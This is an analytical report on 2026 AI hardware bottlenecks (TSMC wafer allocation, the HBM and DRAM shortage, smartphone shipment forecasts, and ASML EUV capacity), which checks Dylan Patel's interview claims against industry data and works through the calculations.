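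Outside firms are easing the packaging shortage. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that contract packaging companies that work with TSMC are expanding. Wei also welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, because chips that Intel packages may still come from TSMC's wafers. Packaging brought in only a little over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so TSMC loses more when customers can't get its wafers packaged than when they have them packaged elsewhere.

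### Who got the 3 nm wafers

Dwarkesh, citing SemiAnalysis's numbers from memory, said in March 2026 that Nvidia would have more than 70 percent of N3 capacity by 2027, and he wondered why TSMC would allow that. Nvidia spreads its GPUs across many small cloud companies so that no buyer becomes too powerful, and TSMC could do the same with its wafers.

Patel answered that Nvidia had told TSMC how much it wanted well before Google or Amazon did, signed orders it could not cancel and may have paid deposits. Google and Amazon had meanwhile run into delays of a few months with some of their own chips. TSMC also checked whether other parts, such as circuit boards and memory, would be available, and found that Nvidia had secured them.

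Patel says Google was late in asking TSMC for more capacity. Over about six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis saw planned TPU output rise several times, and Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Patel says much of it was for Anthropic, whose computing team included former Google employees who had seen the shortage coming before Google did. Then Google's image generator Nano Banana and its Gemini 3 model brought in many new users, and Google asked for still more. According to Patel, TSMC replied that it was sold out, could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026, and would work on 2027. Google has since had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs, although its own TPUs would suit it better.

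Patel also said that TSMC prefers orders for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server, because that market grows more steadily, though more slowly. TSMC would therefore rather give Amazon wafers for its Graviton CPUs than for its Trainium AI chips, and it prefers AMD's CPU orders to AMD's GPU orders. He said Apple was moving to N2, might sell fewer phones as memory prices rose, and was talking to other manufacturers because it felt squeezed at TSMC.

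Patel called the story of Google and Anthropic "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data centres. His firm tracks the orders, but he inferred what Google's managers understood and when. Public statements support some of the story. Google and Anthropic announced in October 2025 that Anthropic would get up to a million TPUs. Nvidia's filings show that its commitments to suppliers rose from about $30 billion in spring 2025 to about $50 billion that October, and Patel put its long-term contracts at $90 billion by March. Those figures cover memory and other parts as well as TSMC's wafers, but they fit his claim that Nvidia committed early. Only Patel's account supports the offer of 5 to 10 percent.

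The evidence for a preference for CPUs is weaker. Wei confirmed in July that TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, which all use the same processes. He also said that AI agents had revived demand for CPUs, since agents run ordinary software as well as models, but he didn't say that CPUs had priority. In September, Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, that Amazon's chip unit had gained 3 nm capacity because it was preparing more AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for Graviton CPUs over Trainium AI chips.

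The same sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, so Apple remained a leading customer after moving to a newer process. Patel's remark that N2 could make only mobile chips was too strong, since AMD had already announced N2 for its next server CPU and its next accelerator. TSMC says phones and AI are both driving demand for the process.

TSMC seems to have kept its prices below what buyers would pay and rationed supply largely by who committed first. Memory makers more or less let prices decide who got their chips, and Wei joked in July that he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 67.7. But he said that customers couldn't survive if TSMC raised its prices four- or fivefold, and that he wanted them to trust the company. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*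 relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, of a rise of up to 20 percent, which is small for a product in such short supply.

Orders that customers can't cancel and steady customers both protect TSMC if demand collapses. Wanting that protection could therefore explain both Nvidia's large share and TSMC's supposed preference for CPUs. Dwarkesh worries about one dominant buyer, but Wei told another analyst that concentration was "not our concern", since many new AI companies were also becoming customers.

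### Why suppliers build less than customers ask for

Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic know they need X amount of computing, but Nvidia, which is less convinced about AI, builds "X - 1". Nvidia's suppliers in turn build less than Nvidia asks for, and some build only half of what AI companies say they need. Small cuts compound, so if four companies in a row each build 90 percent of what their customer asks for, the last builds only 66 percent of the original request. Memory makers also invested too little, for similar reasons.

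Wei had a good reason to discount his customers' forecasts. He said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." If three chip companies each expect to win half of a market, each forecast may be reasonable, but together the companies will ask TSMC for 50 percent more chips than they can sell.

TSMC has to commit to a fab years before selling the fab's first wafer, while a cloud company can cancel a data centre in a few weeks. During the last shortage, TSMC learned how risky this is. In 2020 and 2021, many buyers ordered more chips than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. When phone and PC sales fell in 2022, these buyers used up their stocks instead of ordering more. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9 percent in dollars in 2023, and it cut capital expenditure from $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion. It also put off 7 nm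 production at a planned fab in Kaohsiung, a site it later used for N2.

Investing too little can also hurt TSMC. After the financial crisis of 2008, Morris Chang returned to run the company and more than doubled its capital expenditure in 2010. The smartphone boom then filled the new fabs. Caution is also hard to justify at today's prices. The $20 billion fab described earlier makes up to 50,000 wafers a month and has fixed costs of $5 billion a year, excluding research. At a price of $30,000 and a variable cost of $1,700 per wafer, it breaks even at about 30 percent of capacity. A glut would lower prices and raise that threshold, but TSMC could still badly overestimate demand without losing money on the fab.

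TSMC now checks the forecasts itself. Wei said in July that the company looks at the location, construction and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to inspect building sites and power supplies. These checks can show whether a customer has somewhere to put the chips it orders, but not whether anyone will pay enough for the computing once the data centre opens.

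### TSMC's investment up to October 2026

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned up to $56 billion for 2026, according to Longport. In July it raised the 2026 range from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2025. Wei said the main reason was growing demand, but that machines had also become more expensive, so some of the increase does not add capacity. About 70 to 80 percent of the budget goes to advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing and masks. Test machines are also scarce, and Wei said TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is.

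TSMC also kept raising its sales forecast for 2026. In January it expected revenue in dollars to grow by nearly 30 percent, in July by slightly more than 40 percent, and in October by 44 percent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. TSMC had sold nearly everything it could make at the leading edge, so it had underestimated how much it could produce and charge, as well as how much customers wanted. This fits Patel's complaint that the industry's forecasts are repeatedly too low.

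The October results came out as investors were selling chip shares because they doubted that AI companies could keep paying for data centres. TSMC replied that it saw no sign of slowing demand, even after looking at its customers' finances and power supplies (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It was more cautious about phones and other consumer products, where rising component prices were hurting sales. In July Wei had said demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

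Reports of the October call differ on whether supply will tighten. 박 writes that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

The expansion is large by TSMC's standards, since its total capacity has historically grown by only about 4 to 9 percent a year. In spring 2026 TSMC projected that N2 capacity would grow by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said in July that the figure was now higher. TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, without a fixed timetable, and is considering sites in Texas. Wei insists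 that TSMC would have to operate any plant it shares with Musk's Terafab.

TSMC hasn't published a budget for 2027. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, and UBS expected $90 billion, according to 张. More money may not speed up the expansion much. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks, but by October he acknowledged that chipmaking machines were in short supply. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* had concluded in April that supply would probably stay tight for three years because new fabs take so long to build.

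## The memory shortage of 2026

Even if TSMC could fill every order for processor dies, Nvidia would still need eight stacks of HBM for each Rubin. In 2026 the companies that make HBM fell short of demand for almost every kind of DRAM, and the shortage spread to phones and laptops, which use ordinary DRAM.

### From a DRAM cell to an HBM stack

A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. To write a 1, the chip switches the transistor on, charges the capacitor through a wire called the bitline, and switches the transistor off. To read the cell, the chip lets the charge flow back onto the bitline, where an amplifier detects a tiny change in voltage. Reading empties the capacitor, so the chip has to write the bit back. The charge also leaks, so the chip rewrites every cell about 15 to 30 times a second.

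Shrinking the cell is hard because the capacitor must still hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect. Manufacturers have maintained its ability to hold charge by making it taller. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that capacitors are now nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide and store only tens of thousands of electrons. DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, compared with a 100-fold rise per decade in the industry's best years. New processes still help, and Samsung's latest gets about 70 percent more bits from a wafer than the one two generations earlier. But to increase output quickly, manufacturers now need more wafers.

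To make HBM, a memory company runs thousands of copper columns through a DRAM wafer, much as TSMC does with a CoWoS interposer. It then stacks the dies so that the columns connect, and puts them on a base die that communicates with the processor. Each stack in a Rubin package has 12 DRAM dies of 3 gigabytes, or 36 gigabytes, and the package's eight stacks hold 288 gigabytes.

The copper columns and extra circuits take up space that could have held memory cells, and a bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If each bit takes twice the usual area and 3 percent of stacks fail with each die added, 69 percent of 12-die stacks work (0.97¹² = 0.69), and each good bit uses 2.9 times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to industry estimates. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a report from Patel's firm, puts the ratio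 at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4, the generation in Rubin. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* also gives three. The speeds Nvidia wants raise the ratio further, because makers have to reject stacks that work but run too slowly.

### What the extra wafers buy

A processor exchanges data with memory along its edges, and even the largest die doesn't have much edge. An HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of it, and each of the stack's 2,048 connections carries about 10 billion bits a second:

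2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2.56 terabytes per second

Patel said the same space fits 64 or 128 connections to ordinary DRAM, each making 6.4 to 8 billion transfers a second. That gives 51 to 128 gigabytes per second, so HBM is 20 to 50 times as fast. Nvidia's reduced specification for Rubin is 19.2 terabytes per second over eight stacks, or 2.4 terabytes per second for each stack.

### Why long contexts need so much memory

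While a language model writes, it keeps notes on every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. These notes are the KV cache. For each token, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Meta has published the design of its Llama 3.1 70B model, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. At 8 bits each, the model's 70 billion weights fill 70 of a Rubin's 288 gigabytes, which leaves 218 for users' caches.

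| Length of text | Cache per user | Users who fit on one Rubin | Time to read one cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 665 | 0.02 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 83 | 0.14 ms |
| 32,000 tokens | 10.5 GB | 20 | 0.55 ms |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 5 | 2.2 ms |

A chip that could serve hundreds of people with shorter texts can serve only five when each text is 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The chip also has to reread a user's entire cache for each token it writes for them, so long texts use up memory bandwidth as well as space.

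Newer models have smaller caches. DeepSeek's V3 compresses its keys and values to about 70,000 bytes per token, roughly a fifth of Llama's figure, although the model is nearly ten times as large. But the cache still grows with every token, and AI agents that work for hours on a large codebase read and produce a lot of tokens. Patel said his firm had been arguing since 2024 that models which reason at length before answering would cause a surge in demand for memory.

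The shortage also affects ordinary DRAM, because AI servers use it alongside HBM. Chiam and colleagues report that each CPU in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as in the previous generation. A rack has 36 of these CPUs, so it contains about 55 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. It also contains 21 terabytes of HBM, which takes up more wafer area than the ordinary DRAM despite its smaller capacity.

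### Why the memory makers built so little

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all DRAM outside China, and all three lost heavily in 2023. Micron had a net loss of $5.8 billion for its financial year. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, about $6 billion, and Samsung's chip division, which includes its foundry, lost 14.9 trillion won, about $11 billion. The end of the pandemic's over-ordering hurt all three far more than TSMC.

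Memory makers have been through this many times. DRAM from one company is much like DRAM from another, so nobody can hold prices up in a glut. Once a company has paid for a fab, it does better to keep it running as long as wafers sell for more than the cash cost of making them. Output therefore stays high when demand drops, and prices fall further. Patel and colleagues write that the Windows boom of 1993 and 1994 pushed leading makers' gross margins well above 50 percent. Companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60 percent. Of the 20 or so significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s, three or four are left.

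When prices recovered in 2024, the surviving memory makers mostly upgraded their existing fabs. Patel said it took about a year for demand from long contexts to affect memory prices, and another three to six months for the makers to start building. In hindsight they were too cautious, but companies that had lost billions the year before had little reason to expand based on a forecast of chatbot demand.

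Patel expected no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028, and the makers' plans at the start of 2026 were consistent with this. SK Hynix planned to open its first fab at Yongin, South Korea, in 2027, Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho fab in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start its next plant at Pyeongtaek in 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

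A memory fab that opens in 2027 won't reach full output that year. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* estimates that building a memory fab and bringing it up to scale takes three to five years, and GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*, summarising the same research, dates the new supply to 2029 or 2030. Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC expects some relief earlier, in the second half of 2028. New capacity will probably go to AI and other servers first, so phone makers may wait longest.

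### Prices and contracts in late 2026

Deloitte found that the DRAM in AI servers roughly doubled in price in the first quarter of 2026. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and were expected to rise by about 20 percent in the fourth. Together, those three rises would triple the price in nine months.

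Many buyers paid less than that. In 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), TrendForce puts the industry's third-quarter DRAM revenue at more than $192.6 billion, up 24.5 percent. Unless shipments fell, the average price can't have risen by 40 percent. Long-term agreements explain part of the difference. The big North American cloud companies negotiated multi-year contracts, then ordered more server memory. Price caps in such contracts now cover nearly half of the volume sold, and *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) notes that some sellers' prices have therefore lagged behind the market.

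IDC estimates that supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory that phones and servers use for storage. NAND prices are rising too, and TrendForce forecasts an increase of 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

Everyone else competes for what remains. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. Since TrendForce finds that total shipments are still growing, this forecast makes more sense as a description of what buyers without long-term agreements can get than of total supply.

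The price rises are at least slowing. TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM, in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), are:

| Quarter | Rise over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

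On these figures, DRAM would cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. TrendForce also expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the memory in a single Rubin would cost roughly $7,000 to $12,700.

Memory makers used to earn much more on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, which encouraged them to convert wafers to HBM. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote, margins on ordinary DRAM had nearly matched or passed those on contracted HBM. Nvidia and its rivals will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 if they want a larger share of the wafers, and each additional wafer used for HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer.

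### China's CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, has added capacity while its larger rivals waited for buildings. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) cites estimates from Citrini, now part of SemiAnalysis, that CXMT made about 240,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and could reach 350,000 to 375,000 by the end of 2026, close to Micron's capacity.

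CXMT's share of sales is smaller than its wafer count might suggest. *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (闫, 2026) puts it at 10 percent for the second quarter of 2026, making CXMT the fourth-largest supplier. Counterpoint, another research firm, put the share at 7 percent, according to *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026).

CXMT has the money to expand. Investors valued it at about $545 billion soon after it listed its shares in July. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes how profits from the shortage are paying for its move towards HBM. The company wants 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030, but *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) identifies access to advanced chipmaking tools as the bottleneck.

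For now, CXMT mainly helps computer buyers. Corsair and other memory module brands use more and more of its chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production by late November. CXMT can therefore ease the HBM shortage only indirectly, by supplying ordinary DRAM that the other three then don't have to make.

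### Testing Patel's forecast for phones

Patel said in March 2026 that annual smartphone sales, which had already fallen from 1.4 billion to about 1.1 billion, might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. He expected most of the decline to be in cheap phones, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have slim profit margins.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
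| Patel, March | 800 million | 500–600 million |
| Chiam and colleagues, March (all consumer devices) | down 10–15% | – |
| IDC, August | down 16.7% | about 1,025 million |
| Counterpoint, November | down 13.9% | down another 6% |
| IDC, December | 1,090 million, down 14% | 953 million, down 12.6% |

*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gives the August figure for 2026, and *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (IANS, 2026) gives Counterpoint's. *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (快科技, 2026) gives IDC's December totals, including a small recovery to 982 million in 2028.

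Patel's figure of 800 million phones for 2026 was much too low. Phone makers shipped 1.27 billion in 2025, so it would have meant a fall of 37 percent. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that third-quarter shipments fell by a record 22 percent to 255.3 million, but even that is a rate of more than a billion a year. His own firm did far better with its written forecast, published the day before the interview, of a 10 to 15 percent fall in consumer devices. His figure for 2027 could still come true, but shipments would have to fall by about half in one year.

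He was right about which phones would disappear. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025, but expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8 percent in 2027. Part of the drop in cheap phones comes from price increases, since a phone that used to cost $190 and now costs $230 is no longer in the category. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. Phone makers' total revenue would therefore rise slightly in 2027, despite the lost sales.

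Patel gave the example of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM. That memory used to cost Apple about $50, at $3 to $4 a gigabyte, and now costs about $150, at $12 a gigabyte. Storage has also become more expensive, so he thought the buyer would pay $250 more. His guess is consistent with IDC's, which expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent, or $100 to $300 on a $1,000 phone. PCs are in a similar position. Shipments are down 13.9 percent in 2026, to 255 million, and are forecast to fall to 227 million in 2027.

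The fall in consumer device shipments frees little memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent cut in shipments would release 11 billion gigabits, about 3 percent of all DRAM demand in 2026. A 14 percent cut would release about 15.5 billion. But a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, so the wafers freed by the 14 percent cut would make 4 billion to 5 billion gigabits of it. That is 11 to 15 percent of the year's HBM demand, enough for around two million Rubin GPUs. Even this may not add to planned supply, since memory makers seem to have allowed for a 10 to 15 percent drop in shipments when they planned their output.

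### Does memory take 30 percent of capital expenditure?

Patel agreed with Dwarkesh that memory would take about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* traces the figure to SemiAnalysis, which put the share at 8 percent in 2023 and 2024. Deloitte also estimates roughly 30 percent for data centre investment. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gave a higher estimate for the large cloud companies, 47 percent in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

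Based on sales figures, 30 percent seems to have been reasonable in March but too low by autumn. DRAM makers took in about $350 billion in the second and third quarters combined. If half of that came from the cloud companies, directly or through the servers they buy, they spent $175 billion on DRAM in six months. Deloitte expects their capital expenditure to exceed $1 trillion for the year, so DRAM alone would be about 35 percent of half a year's spending, not counting NAND. The share also depends on whether one counts what Nvidia pays for memory, which is less than the market rate, or what it charges after adding its own margin.

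TrendForce's forecast that memory will make up 68 percent of capital expenditure in 2027 is hard to believe. It also expects total capital expenditure to grow by 50 percent. If memory's share rose from 47 to 68 percent, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9 percent in a year when TSMC expects to sell far more AI chips.

### Slower accelerators with ordinary DRAM

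Dwarkesh suggested using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM for some AI work, such as a slower version of Claude that Anthropic could sell as "Claude Slow". A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and an AI agent that works alone for hours doesn't need to answer instantly.

Patel replied that companies can already trade speed for price on HBM. He thought Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed, but doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. "Nobody" is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell half-price processing to customers who can wait up to a day. But those customers want cheap use of fast chips at quiet times rather than slow chips.

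His technical objection is better. With ordinary DRAM along the same edges, a Rubin would have at most about 1 terabyte per second of bandwidth instead of 19.2. To serve the five Llama users with 128,000 tokens each, the chip has to read 280 gigabytes of weights and caches for every round of tokens, which takes 15 milliseconds with HBM and would take 273 with ordinary DRAM. Each user's speed would fall from 69 tokens a second to fewer than four, and the scarce 3 nm processor would be idle nearly all the time. Adding more memory wouldn't help much, because each extra user adds another 42 gigabytes to read.

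The swap would also make poor use of DRAM wafers. The slow chip needs a quarter to a third as much wafer area for the same capacity but gets about a nineteenth of the bandwidth. HBM therefore provides about five or six times as much bandwidth per wafer, and bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text.

Ordinary DRAM is more useful for data that isn't needed immediately. When an agent pauses while a program runs, the operator can move the agent's cache from HBM to the memory attached to the CPU and bring it back later. This is one use for the 55 terabytes in a Rubin rack. Some AI chips also use GDDR7, a fast DRAM developed for graphics cards, and 蘇 reports that AI is now the main source of demand for it. But GDDR7 is also in short supply, because makers give their advanced capacity to server memory first.

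### Three-dimensional DRAM

The other way out of the shortage is to get many more bits from each wafer. Engineers measure a DRAM cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the smallest width the process can print. Today's cell covers 6F². The next design stands the transistor upright beneath the capacitor and covers 4F², which would fit 50 percent more cells into the same area. After that, the makers plan to stack cells in layers on one wafer, as they already do with NAND.

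HBM also stacks memory, but every die in the stack comes from its own wafer, so 12 layers take 12 dies' worth of processing. To make 3D DRAM, a fab would deposit many layers, then etch and fill them together, so each EUV exposure would produce many more bits. The main difficulty is the capacitor, which would lie on its side and cover far more area than it does standing up. A maker would need many layers just to match the density of flat DRAM.

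Patel thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to work but doesn't expect it until the end of this decade or early in the next. Making it would require a different mix of machines, with many more for deposition and etching, so the fabs that open in 2027 and 2028 would need extensive refitting first.

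## ASML's EUV machines and the ceiling on AI chips in 2030

TSMC and the memory makers need EUV lithography machines for their new fabs and can buy them only from ASML. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He argues that packaging lines, power supplies and data centres are simpler to build than EUV machines, so companies will resolve those shortages first. He estimates that the world's EUV machines could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips in 2030 if they made nothing else.

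### How an EUV machine prints a layer

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is roughly

width = k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the mask and the photoresist and is about 0.3 in practice. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nm. ASML's standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. A fab can print finer lines with DUV by splitting one layer's pattern over several masks and exposing the wafer once for each. This is called multi-patterning, and every extra mask adds processing steps and another chance of misalignment.

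To make the light, the machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. Each droplet is thinner than a human hair. A weak laser pulse flattens it into a disc, and a much stronger pulse then heats the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Patel described three pulses, which fits the 1,000-watt source ASML demonstrated in early 2026. That source shapes each droplet with two weak pulses before the strong one, but most machines now in fabs use only one weak pulse.

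Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even an ordinary mirror would absorb the light, so Zeiss, the German optics company, coats each mirror with 40 to 50 pairs of very thin layers. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength of the light, so the weak reflections from all the layers add up, and the mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light. The layers are molybdenum and silicon, not molybdenum and ruthenium as Patel recalled, although a thin ruthenium cap often protects the top.

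He also said that each machine has about 18 mirrors. The usual count is ten or eleven, six of them in the optics that project the pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light that hits it, so after ten mirrors and the mask, which is itself a mirror, about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹ = 0.02). With 18 mirrors, even without the mask, only 0.16 percent would be left, and the machine would be far too slow.

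The optics project a narrow strip of the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions until the strip has covered one printing field, and then the wafer moves to the next. The optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer and needs much stronger acceleration, although Patel said both accelerate at nine times the force of gravity. A machine that processes 230 wafers an hour has less than 16 seconds for each one.

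Before the exposure, sensors locate marks that earlier steps left on the wafer. The machine uses their positions to calculate how the wafer has shifted, stretched or bent since the last layer, and adjusts its movements to match. It has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another.

The combined error from all the moving parts must stay within the 3 nm allowed between layers. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so nine errors of 1 nm each would reach that limit (√9 = 3). That is why Patel says most moving parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

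### Why ASML has no rival

ASML took more than twenty years to bring EUV to market. In the late 1990s, Intel and other chipmakers paid American national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML joined their consortium, but its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon did not. Nikon built test machines and later gave up. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006 but did not reach significant sales until around 2018. In the meantime, Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for the research and bought shares in ASML. ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes the light source, and later nearly a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor division.

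A new competitor would have to develop a light source, find someone other than Zeiss to make the mirrors, and persuade a chipmaker to risk equipping a fab with its machines. Patel thought China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade, and he knew of nobody else who was close.

ASML depends on a few specialists. Patel divides the machine into four main parts: the light source from San Diego, the mask stage from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

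Zeiss has to make around 650 mirrors for 65 EUV machines, at ten mirrors each. That is too many for a laboratory but too few for ordinary mass production, and each mirror needs slow polishing, coating and measurement. Patel called the work "quite artisanal" and guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. Zeiss's semiconductor division employs several thousand people, though some of them make optics for DUV machines.

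These suppliers can also fall short when a forecast is wrong. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, than customers ended up wanting. Shipments were weak in the first half of 2026 as a result, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July results call. ASML hoped to catch up in the second half, but only enough to match its 2025 total of about 130 machines.

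Weak demand, as well as difficult manufacturing, helps explain why EUV output grew so slowly before 2026. ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023 but only 44 in 2024, when customers were ordering less. That drop gave ASML little reason to ask Zeiss for twice as many mirrors. In 2025 it shipped 48 machines, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

### From machines to gigawatts

Patel counts how many times the wafers for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips go through an EUV machine, and he gets a total of about 2 million passes. He puts a 3 nm wafer at 20 passes. A 5 nm wafer needs about 14, and DRAM wafers account for the rest of the 2 million.

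| Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 at 3 nm | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 6,000 at 5 nm | about 14 | 84,000 |
| 170,000 of DRAM | about 4.8 | 816,000 |
| All | | 2,000,000 |

Patel assumes that an EUV machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 591,300 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,300 = 3.4 machines per gigawatt

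He rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines and will receive 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year until deliveries reach 100 in 2030. That makes about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year, or 207 without the rounding. His estimate of how many machines chipmakers already have is reasonable, or perhaps a little low, since ASML sold about 300 between 2018 and 2025.

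Patel was struck by how little of the money spent on data centres goes to ASML. He put the price of a machine at $300 million to $400 million, so the machines for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs $50 billion. ASML sold 48 machines for €11.6 billion in 2025, which suggests a somewhat lower price of about €240 million each. A machine lasts at least ten years, and 3.4 machines making the chips for a gigawatt every year would support $500 billion of data centres over ten years.

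An AI company would therefore hardly notice if the price of EUV machines doubled. Patel called ASML one of the most generous companies in the world because it has never raised prices faster than it has improved the machines. That may be changing. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in July that the market gave ASML more room to raise prices than in the past and that the company was doing so, StatementDog reports. Because customers order far ahead, the increases will take time to show up in sales.

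### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the others.

| Change | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 115 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 317 |
| Half as many 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | 285 |
| ASML raises output by 30% every year from 2027 to 2030 | 255 |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 223 |
| 25 EUV passes per leading-edge wafer instead of 20 | 182 |
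| Only machines delivered by the end of 2029 count | 179 |
| 8 EUV passes per DRAM wafer instead of 4.8 | 163 |
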